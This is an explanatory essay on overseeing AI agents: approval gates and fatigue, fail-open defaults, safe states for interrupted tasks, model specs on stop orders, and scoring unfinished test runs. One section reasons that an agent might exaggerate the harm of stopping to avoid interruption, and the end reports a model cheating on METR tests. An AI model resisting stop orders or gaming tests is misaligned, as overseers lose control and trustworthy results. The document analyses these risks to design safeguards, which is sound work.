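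Much of the harm from the outage fell on Google's customers and the people who used their services. *GCP Outage June 2025* (2025), an analysis by the insurer Parametrix, found disruption at roughly 16% of the more than 7,000 software and cloud providers the company monitors. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that several of the software company's services failed completely or slowed badly for almost three hours. Ventrata warned that some orders and payments might not go through.

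As in San Francisco, the failure also disrupted the systems used to report it. Google's public status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

### What Google decided to let through

Google responded by promising to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that "if a corresponding check fails, Service Control can still serve API requests". Most customers use the cloud through API requests, which one program sends to another.

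The risk depends on which check fails. If a quota check fails open for three hours, some customers may exceed their limits, run up large bills or slow the service for others. If an authorisation check fails open, a stranger might be able to read or delete a customer's data. Google's report doesn't specify whether the promise covers both. With one default for both checks, Google would have to choose between an outage and a possible breach. Splitting the program into parts at least lets Google allow requests through without a quota check while still refusing unauthorised ones.

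Another Google failure five weeks later shows a limit of failing open. As Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) records, someone disconnected the wrong switch and cut off part of a network's control system. The network failed open as designed and kept carrying traffic. But its layout changed while the control system was out of reach, so the map of that layout went out of date and the network began losing data. Letting a system continue without a check is safest for a short time, while the last information from the checker is still accurate.

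### When the reviewer of AI agents goes down

The same problems can affect an approval gate for AI agents. If the reviewing model fails, every agent that depends on it loses its reviewer at once. Claude Code's agents usually retry automatically when the reviewer is unavailable. If thousands retry together, they could overload the reviewer just as it recovers, as the restarts did in us-central1. Random delays that grow longer with each attempt would reduce this risk.

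If one person takes over from the failed model, reviewing 2,000 waiting requests at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours. Many of the requests may raise the same question, such as whether agents may write to a new storage location during the outage. The reviewer could answer that question once, check a small sample to confirm that the requests are alike, and then apply the answer to the rest. Requests to delete things should be reviewed individually, because the reviewer needs to check whether anyone needs the particular folder.

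The gate should sort the remaining requests by urgency, not just by order of arrival. A request to delete the 40,000 old files can wait until the next day, since the delay only uses a little storage, while a request to restart a hospital's booking system may be urgent even if it arrived last. The gate can sort them this way only if each request includes a description of what will happen while it waits, and an operator has to collect that information before the outage begins.

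## Do blocking defaults lead people to switch oversight off?

A gate that holds an action until somebody answers is only useful if that person reads the request. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI argue, as does Anthropic, that users who see too many prompts approve them by habit, write rules that exempt whole groups of commands, or turn the gate off. If so, a gate that blocks by default could let more harm through than one that interrupts people less. Both companies offer an automated reviewer as the alternative, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

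### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

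The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

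These testers would have added little as a second check. If they had looked only at what the reviewer let through, they would have caught six of 116 commands (the cases in the top right), raising overall detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Fatigue within the session explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving from other work, failed to see what a command would do, or not cared much about a test environment.

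### What the setting changes

With 1,053 sessions, the true rate for testers like these is probably between 12% and 16%. It is less clear whether the testers resemble developers at work. They had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them careless, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The reviewer's job was easier than in ordinary use, where most of its known misses came from misjudging whether the user had consented. That question doesn't arise when a command is plainly dangerous and has nothing to do with the task.

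Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused in this experiment, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100% without finishing any work. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning, and the fall from 17% to 5% would partly reflect differences between the testers.

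The experiment is good evidence that people can approve dangerous commands at a very high rate when prompts are routine and the stakes are low. It is weaker evidence of how often developers approve them in their own projects, and it did not test whether people write exceptions or disable the gate.

### Approvals, exceptions and bypasses

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported in March. This rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because a careful person would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which is not subject to fatigue, approved 99% of the requests it received.

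Anthropic says the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the refusal option as "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. Many of the rejections are probably requests for edits rather than safety decisions, but they suggest that users read at least some of what the agent shows them.

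The figures on exceptions are better evidence, because users have to create exceptions deliberately. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is much the same. It's unclear whether these are shares of all users, which would mean nearly half have a rule that broad, or only of those with a rule, which would mean about a quarter of all users do.

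In the storage example, a user with such a rule would never see a request to delete the 40,000 files if the agent used a short Python script.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Anthropic does not report why. Some users may bypass the checks inside an isolated environment, where this can be reasonable.

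Trębacz and colleagues describe the same three responses among users of Codex:

- **Switching to Full Access mode**, in which the sandbox no longer limits what the agent can do.
- **Writing rules that are too permissive.** In OpenAI's internal traffic, "a sizable minority" of users allowed every command that begins with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with its checks turned off.
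- **Approving commands without fully understanding them**, because of fatigue, a lack of expertise, or both.

They give no rates for any of the three, so their account supports Anthropic's description but not its numbers. They add lack of expertise as a cause, and showing users fewer commands will not help them judge commands they don't understand.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a company's live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in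 auto mode, where the automated reviewer decides. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, users chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is the better safeguard.

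The comparison could also understate the benefit of auto mode. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong.

Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the pipeline may not flag auto mode and manual sessions equally often. If it flagged one in 100 auto mode sessions and one in 1,000 manual ones, serious harm would appear in about 24 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions and about six of every 100,000 manual ones. That would reverse the ranking. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

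Even if the gap is real, habitual approval may not be the cause. Broad rules that auto mode suspends stay in force in manual mode, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run under such a rule without anyone seeing a prompt.

### What independent researchers found

University research supports the claim that many developers approve agents' actions by habit. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

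Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

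Developers are more careful with some requests than with others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permissions. About a fifth of the 107 said they approved requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. In the interviews behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people also said they adjusted their attention to the stakes and the time they had, although they didn't notice some lapses at the time. Both studies rely on self-reports, and Anthropic's testers might have described themselves in the same way.

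*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used code review records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines fell from an average of about 1.0 per review to 0.8. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, but Yu and colleagues could not measure that. The reviewers were still far from approving everything. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of code review, found a change in behaviour but not the predicted decline in the language of the comments.

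There is less evidence on exceptions and bypasses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. Such reports can show how damage happens, but not how risky a bypass is, because they leave out the cases where a bypass did no damage.

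Experienced users who approve fewer individual actions may still be supervising the agent by interrupting it when needed. New users of Claude Code auto-approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder reports that experienced users grant the agent more freedom. But usage records cited by Wu and colleagues show that experienced users also interrupt it more often. Someone who watches the agent and stops it when it goes wrong is still overseeing it, although stopping it then is too late if the action can't be undone.

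### Would fewer prompts restore attention?

Research on alarms offers two explanations for inattention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* cites work on the vigilance decrement, in which people notice less the longer they keep watch, and on the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms make people respond less. Shorter shifts should help with the vigilance decrement, and removing harmless prompts with the cry-wolf effect. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), which cites studies of alarm fatigue in intensive care, proposes measuring how burdened a reviewer is and directing requests accordingly.

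For comparison, a 2013 study cited by the blog tianpan.co (2026) found that users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. This rate alone can't show whether users had become less attentive or had good reason to think the warnings were false alarms.

The closest test of asking people less often did not find that it helped them block unrequested actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten for people to review, including all seven unrequested ones. The group that reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of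 the unrequested ones, and the group that reviewed ten blocked 53.9%.

Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a full working day. Yan's participants judged different actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%. But each of Yan's prompts explained in plain language what the agent would do, including any amount or recipient, and this may matter as much as the number of prompts.

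Yan asked a third group to set standing rules before the day began. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only ten. These choices differ sharply from the broad exceptions in Claude Code. That may be because the two groups of users are very different, but it would also fit the idea that people write exceptions after they have seen the prompts for a while.

Simulations suggest that safety depends on which actions are sent to a reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending every risky action to the reviewer can be less safe than sending a selection. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) finds that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. In its simulations, attackers who flooded a reviewer with requests always succeeded when the number of prompts was unlimited, and succeeded 45%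 to 60% of the time when it was limited. Both papers assume how fatigue develops instead of measuring it in people.

People may defer to an agent even when it makes few requests. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an agent. On each of four analytical decisions, the agent favoured one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The specialists followed it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, but the result gives reason to doubt that a person who sees only a few requests will judge them independently.

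### Asking less without letting more through

Nearly all of this evidence is about asking too often, so a supporter of failing closed can reply that it has little bearing on what a gate should do when no one answers. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers answered the prompts, and 910 of them said yes. A gate that failed open on silence would have let through the same 910 commands.

Claude Code's settings separate how often users are prompted from whether actions run by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, users see almost no prompts in either "dontAsk" or "bypassPermissions" mode, but "dontAsk" blocks actions by default, while "bypassPermissions" lets nearly everything run.

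The reply works well against habitual approval, but less well against bypassing. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight and finds it was blocked after ten minutes has a reason to disable the gate, even without having received any approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues note that Codex's default restrictions often make long background sessions impossible. One of Vorwerck's interviewees, an engineering manager at Garner Health, complained about maintaining lists of approved commands and watching the agent's commands get rejected.

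How much a blocking default annoys people depends on how often it applies. In OpenAI's snapshot, manual approval would have stopped the agent 720 times, which would give almost anyone a reason to look for a way around it. The automated reviewer left only three actions for the user, and holding those until the user comes back is a small burden.

| Remedy | Does it reduce requests to a person? | What happens without an answer |
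|---|---|---|
| Sandbox in which the agent works freely | Yes | Blocks actions beyond the sandbox |
| Automated reviewer | Yes | Blocks if the reviewer gives no verdict |
| Narrow rule, such as allowing one test command | Yes | Blocks everything else that needs approval |
| Broad rule, such as allowing any Python command | Yes | Lets almost anything run in that form |
| Bypass mode | Yes | Lets nearly everything run |
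| Timeout that counts as approval | No | Lets the action run |
| Rotating reviewers | No | Blocks |

Treating a timeout as approval is a poor remedy for fatigue, because the user still gets every prompt and ignoring one now has the same effect as approving it. A broad approval rule reduces the prompts, but it also removes the check on dangerous commands that match the rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly distinguishes always-allow rules, which silently widen what the agent can do, from sandboxes, which keep it within limits if configured correctly.

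Automated reviewers also make mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that using one is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's reviewer missed. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. Developers gave similar answers when Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy. More than half of the answers were limits on the agent, a clear view of its actions or a way to reverse them.

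For requests that still need a person, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the right expertise, and excluding anyone who benefits from an approval. With coding agents, the reviewer usually does benefit, because the user who approves the command is the one waiting for the result.

An operator can check whether its reviewers still read the prompts by repeating Anthropic's test with twenty planted commands that cannot run. That would be enough to distinguish a group that catches 5% from one that catches 60%. If the reviewers approve nearly all of the planted commands, the gate delays work without providing much protection.

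## When is stopping halfway worse than finishing?

Blocking an action before it starts has a predictable result. If an agent was about to move a folder of 40,000 files, for example, the folder stays where it is. Once the action is under way, a block leaves the system in whatever state the agent had reached, and nobody may have checked that anything works in that state.

Deleting files is an easy case. If each request deletes 1,000 files and someone halts the agent after 23 of its 40 requests, 23,000 files are gone and the other 17,000 are usually as usable as before. Other tasks pass through a stage that is worse than both the beginning and the end. An overseer who interrupts one of these can let the agent continue, freeze it where it is, undo its work, or move the system to a safe state, a condition planned in advance in which the system can wait without doing much harm.

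### A database migration stopped after 50,000 accounts

Suppose an agent has to convert the amounts owed in a company's 100,000 customer accounts from dollars to cents, because the company's new billing program requires cents. The company switches off the old billing program at 5 am, the conversion takes 40 minutes, and the new program starts automatically at 6. At 5:20, when the agent has converted half the accounts, a stop order arrives. The person who can decide what to do next starts work at 9.

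If a customer owes $50, a converted account contains 5,000 and an unconverted one contains 50. The new program would bill the converted account correctly but bill the unconverted one for only 50 cents.

Assume that the company sends 1,000 invoices an hour, each wrong invoice costs $20 to correct, and each hour without billing after 6 am costs $1,000. Rerunning the conversion on another night costs $500. If the conversion is faulty, every account it has touched is wrong, and the company has to rerun the conversion whatever the overseer chooses.

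| Choice at 5:20 | Cost if the conversion is correct | Cost if it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the end | $0 | $60,500 |
| Freeze the agent and do nothing else | $30,000 | $60,500 |
| Undo the conversion and go back to the old program | $500 | $500 |
| Safe state: pause the agent and keep billing off | $3,000 | $3,500 |

Freezing the agent costs the same as letting it finish if the conversion is faulty, and $30,000 more if the conversion is correct, because half the accounts are still in the wrong unit when the new program starts at 6. The safe state also leaves the accounts half-converted, but nobody sends invoices from them.

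Continuing is better than undoing only if the chance of a fault is below about 0.8%, so the best choice depends on why the stop order was sent. If an employee sent it after seeing a wrong balance, the chance is far higher, and the agent should undo its work. If a monitoring program sent it automatically after losing its connection, the order is not evidence of a problem with the conversion. In that case, finishing might be best if the agent had already tested the conversion on a copy of the database.

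The agent can't always undo the conversion. To do so, it needs a list of the accounts it has converted, because an account that contains 5,000 could be a converted debt of $50 or an untouched debt of $5,000. It also has to bring back the old billing program, or the new one will bill every customer a hundredth of what they owe. Restoring a backup from before 5 am removes the need for a list but erases any payments customers have made since. If the agent can't undo the conversion, the safe state is cheaper than continuing once the chance of a fault is above 5%.

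Engineers can sometimes avoid leaving a database migration half-finished by running it as a single transaction, which the database reverses automatically if something interrupts it. But they often split large migrations into batches, because a long transaction can lock records that other programs need.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that before an irreversible step, a model should try to limit the problems that a crash or a stop order would cause. It can save a backup, do a trial run, or write down what it has done and how to reverse it. In the migration, a trial run lowers the chance of a fault, and the written record makes it possible to undo the work.

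### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Planning a safe state in advance does not help if the system then moves to the wrong one. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then pulled over with the woman pinned beneath it, dragging her 20 feet (about six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

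Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected and tracked both the woman and the other car, but wrongly classified its collision with her as a side impact, which led it to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi didn't make an emergency stop because it was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the taxi had hit her, and where the taxi itself was.

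Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, but it is a terrible response when someone is under the car. The taxi chose between an emergency stop and pulling over based on how it classified a collision that had only just happened, so the safety of pulling over depended on that classification being right.

Suppose that the taxi staying in its lane carries an expected cost of $2,000 from the risk of another crash, and that driving with a person underneath does $5 million of harm. Pulling over then has the lower expected cost only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.04%. A car that has just tracked a pedestrian in front of it, hit something, and lost track of her has no basis for an estimate that low. It would do better to presume that someone may be underneath until a person or a reliable sensor has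 ruled it out.

Cruise's first account of the crash was also incomplete. According to documents that Bloomberg News reviewed, Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, not that it had then moved again and dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash using both commissioned reports, recounts that Cruise then dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24%. A log of an interrupted action should cover everything until the system finally comes to rest, because the system may move again after it first stops.

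### When a driver does not take over

Regulators have written a detailed rule for an unanswered request in the middle of an action. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers cars that can keep to their lane without the driver's attention. When such a car approaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, which is a warning that the driver must take over. The rule works as follows:

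1. The car warns the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also shuts off any built-in display that the driver was using for something else, as UNECE explains. The car keeps driving in the meantime.
2. If the driver does not respond, the warning becomes more insistent within four seconds.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first warning. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, and the driver can still take control while it does so.

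After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

The default action therefore changes with time. For the first ten seconds the car keeps driving, because braking hard in fast traffic whenever a driver is slow to respond would cause crashes. After that it moves to a planned state, whether the driver is asleep or just ignoring the warning.

This requires a long stretch of road. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the top speed for these systems to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). At that speed, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The regulation aims for braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which adds at least another 160 metres. The car must therefore warn the driver of a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, early enough to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds.

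An overseer of the migration could plan the same way. Undoing the conversion takes as long as the agent has already spent on it, so an agent that started at 5 am has to begin undoing it by 5:30 to finish before billing starts at 6. If it wants a person's approval to continue and allows ten minutes for an answer, it has to ask by 5:20 so that it can still undo the work if nobody replies.

Stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous, and "minimum-risk" only means less dangerous than the alternatives. The 2022 amendments also added provisions on changing lanes. A car that leaves its lane before stopping is less exposed to traffic from behind, but it must correctly detect what is beside it, which was part of the problem in the Cruise case. A safe state can also become unsafe over time, as happened when Waymo cars waited at dark intersections until they were in the way of fire engines.

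### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last few words rule out an off switch that simply freezes the agent. If a button froze it at 5:20 and billing still started at 6, the agent would have halted, but not in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, so each developer has to work out what it means for a given task. Article 14 gives a person the means to stop the system, but it is less specific about silence than the UN regulation, which sets out what the car must do if nobody acts.

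The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards that developers would use to show compliance were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under certain EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that tidies a company's storage or converts its billing records would usually not count as high-risk.

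### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it partway. Anthropic reasons that an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It uses the constitution in training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

This is good advice for doubts the agent could have had at the start. It is less useful if the agent discovers at 5:20 that some balances are in euros. The agent then has the same four choices as an overseer, and unless it can easily undo its work, it should usually go to the safe state and ask. The advice also concerns an agent that stops on its own initiative. It does not permit Claude to continue after a person with authority has told it to stop, because the constitution gives human oversight priority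 over being helpful.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the user and the model agreed in advance on which parts of the task the model could pursue, what side effects were acceptable, and when it had to pause for approval. Every agreement had to include a shutdown timer, after which the model would stop acting until someone confirmed a new agreement. If the model delegated work to other agents, they had to stay within the same limits and obey any stop order.

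In one of OpenAI's examples, a model proposes to book a business trip to London within 24 hours and for no more than $4,000. A timer like this limits how long an agent can go wrong, but it can also leave a task half finished, for example if time runs out after the model has bought the flights but before it has found a hotel. The model could avoid this by checking, before each step that is hard to reverse, that enough time remains for the steps that depend on it.

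Under the 2025 version, the model should also default to inaction if two of its highest-level rules conflict. That makes sense before a task begins. During the migration, though, inaction meant stopping partway, which was at least as bad as continuing, whether or not the conversion was faulty.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026, and the details of the timer rule may have changed. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the new version adds a principle that no user or developer can override. Under this principle, the model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or shut it down, and must follow instructions to pause or stop work. It may object through legitimate channels, but it may not put its own judgement first, even when it is confident.

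The same revision now lets users explicitly override the rule on side effects. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) regrets this in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change could matter in a migration if a user in a hurry tells the agent to skip the backup. The agent would still have to obey a stop order, but it would have fewer good ways to stop.

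### Does permission to finish encourage an agent to resist?

If an agent may continue whenever stopping would be harmful, it has a reason to make stopping look harmful. An agent trained to complete tasks might exaggerate the danger of a pause, or plan the work as one long step with no good moment to interrupt it. The overseer would often have to rely on the agent's own account of what would happen if it stopped, even though the agent gains by continuing.

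OpenAI's rules don't entirely remove this worry. The 2025 Model Spec forbids a model to pursue self-preservation or evasion of shutdown as a goal, but lets it consider them when they are "strictly instrumental" to following its instructions. An agent told to finish the migration could reason that avoiding interruption helps it do so. The 2026 principle addresses that reasoning more directly, since under it an order to stop takes priority over the agent's view of the task. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so an overseer needs protection that does not depend on the agent's obedience.

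One such protection is to approve the stopping points before the work starts. The company could split the migration into 20 two-minute batches of 5,000 accounts. Under the approval, an agent told to stop could finish the current batch and save its list of converted accounts, but would then have to wait. Separate software would keep billing off and cut the agent's access to the database two minutes after the stop order, whatever the agent reported. By resisting, the agent could gain at most two minutes, or 5% of the job. With open-ended permission to finish, it would have gained 20 minutes and completed the migration.

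The person who approves the plan should therefore look at the longest stretch between stopping points as well as the total time. Shorter stretches give the overseer more control but slow the work. If saving the list takes five seconds per batch, 20 batches add less than two minutes to the migration. A thousand batches would add 83 minutes, and the agent would miss the 6 am deadline.

A stopping point approved in advance can still fail if the system misjudges the situation. In the Cruise crash, pulling over was a planned response, and it failed for this reason. A stopping point is more reliable if a separate program can check that its conditions hold. A program can easily check that billing is off, but deciding whether "the remaining accounts are unaffected" takes judgement, and the agent may be the only one in a position to make that judgement.

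An overseer who suspects that an attacker controls the agent should cut its access immediately, because even in two minutes the agent could corrupt another 5,000 accounts. In the migration, this does little more harm than an orderly pause, because the company can keep billing off without the agent's help and work out later which accounts the agent had reached. A car travelling at 130 km/h is different, because if the driver doesn't respond, only the car's own software can stop it safely. The case for letting an agent continue after a stop order is therefore strongest where nothing else can bring the system to a safe state. An operator can weaken that case by building a way to reach a safe state without the agent.

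## How should unfinished test runs be counted?

People who test agents usually give each run a limit on time or on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some runs reach the limit before finishing, some crash, and some end in a result that graders dispute. The tester has to decide how to count each of these before publishing a percentage.

### One hundred runs and three violation rates

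Suppose a company tests whether an agent stays within its permissions while it tidies cloud storage. Of 100 runs, 80 finish without a violation, five contain a violation (such as deleting a folder the user had excluded), and 15 reach the time limit. Nobody has yet looked at what the agent did in those 15.

| How the 15 timeouts count | Calculation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 ÷ 100 | 5% |
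| Dropped | 5 ÷ 85 | 5.9% |
| Violations | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |

Dropping the timeouts may look neutral, but it presumes that they would have contained violations as often as the finished runs did.

The economist Charles Manski has argued since about 1990 that researchers with missing data should first work out what they can conclude without any assumption about the missing part. The rate in these 100 runs must be between 5% and 20%, however the unfinished runs would have ended. These limits are called worst-case bounds, and the gap between them always equals the share of runs that are missing. If 15% of runs still timed out, a test of 10,000 runs would leave the same gap of 15 percentage points. More runs reduce only the sampling error, which for 100 runs widens the range to roughly 2% to 29%.

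The bounds can also show that a test does not settle which of two agents is safer. Suppose a second agent has eight violations, 90 clean runs and two timeouts, so its rate is between 8% and 10%. The first agent has the lower violation rate if timeouts count as clean (5% against 8%) and the higher one if they count as violations (20% against 10%).

### What would justify a narrower range

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. A tester who wants a range narrower than 5% to 20% therefore needs more evidence or an assumption that others will accept.

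The easiest evidence to get is the record of what the agent did before time ran out. If graders read the transcripts of the 15 unfinished runs and find that four already contain a violation, the lower bound rises to 9%. The upper bound stays at 20%, because the other 11 runs might have gone wrong later. But if the time limit was an hour and the company only wants to know how often the agent breaks a rule within an hour, those 11 runs count as complete runs without a violation, and the rate is exactly 9%.

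The company could instead rerun the 15 tasks with twice the time. If 12 finish, one of them with a violation, the range becomes 6% to 9%. But an agent that broke a rule the first time may not do so again, so rerunning works better for estimating an average rate than for finding out what happened in a particular run.

An assumption can also narrow the range. Longer runs give an agent more chances to break a rule, so the company might argue that timed-out runs contain violations at least as often as finished ones. This raises the lower bound to 5.9%. If the company also assumes that timed-out runs contain violations at most twice as often, the upper bound falls from 20% to 6.8%. The second assumption accounts for nearly all of the narrowing, but it is harder to defend.

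Dropping a run is reasonable when its failure had nothing to do with the agent. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of whether models with their cyber safeguards switched off can find their own way into a simulated company network in which nobody had planted a weakness. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 tests when an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Its success rate is 100% if the last test is dropped and 92% if it counts as a failure. The choice hardly matters here, since 11 successes are ample evidence that the model can do this.

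### The cautious presumption depends on the question

Suppose a developer runs a similar test 100 times, and its policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that breaks in on more than 70% of runs. The model succeeds in 60 runs, fails in 25 and reaches the time limit in 15. If timeouts count as failures, the model scores 60% and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. If they count as successes, it scores 75% and the policy requires stronger safeguards.

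Evaluators usually count a timeout as a failure when testing ability, which suits a company that wants to know whether an agent can do its accounts. In a test for dangerous ability, this errs toward underestimating the danger, because an attacker may be willing to let the model run for a week.

| What the tester wants to know | Usual treatment of a timeout | Error it can cause | Cautious presumption |
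|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do useful work? | Failure | Understates a useful ability | Failure |
| Can the agent do something dangerous? | Failure | Understates a dangerous ability | Success |
| Does the agent break rules? | Clean | Understates misconduct | Violation |

The cautious presumption can also be absurd, since an agent that spent its whole hour repeating the same failed command has not shown that it can break into a network. The developer can avoid this by separating what it does from what it records, as an overseer can at an approval gate. The developer can apply the stronger safeguards because the rate might be as high as 75%, and still list the 15 runs as unresolved in its report.

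Evaluators can also try to resolve unfinished runs. In early guidelines, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advised evaluators to treat a failure differently if further work on the test set-up would probably fix it easily. By that reasoning, a model that ran out of tokens halfway through a promising attack should get more tokens before anyone records a failure. METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way when it published the advice.

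### Successes won by cheating

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

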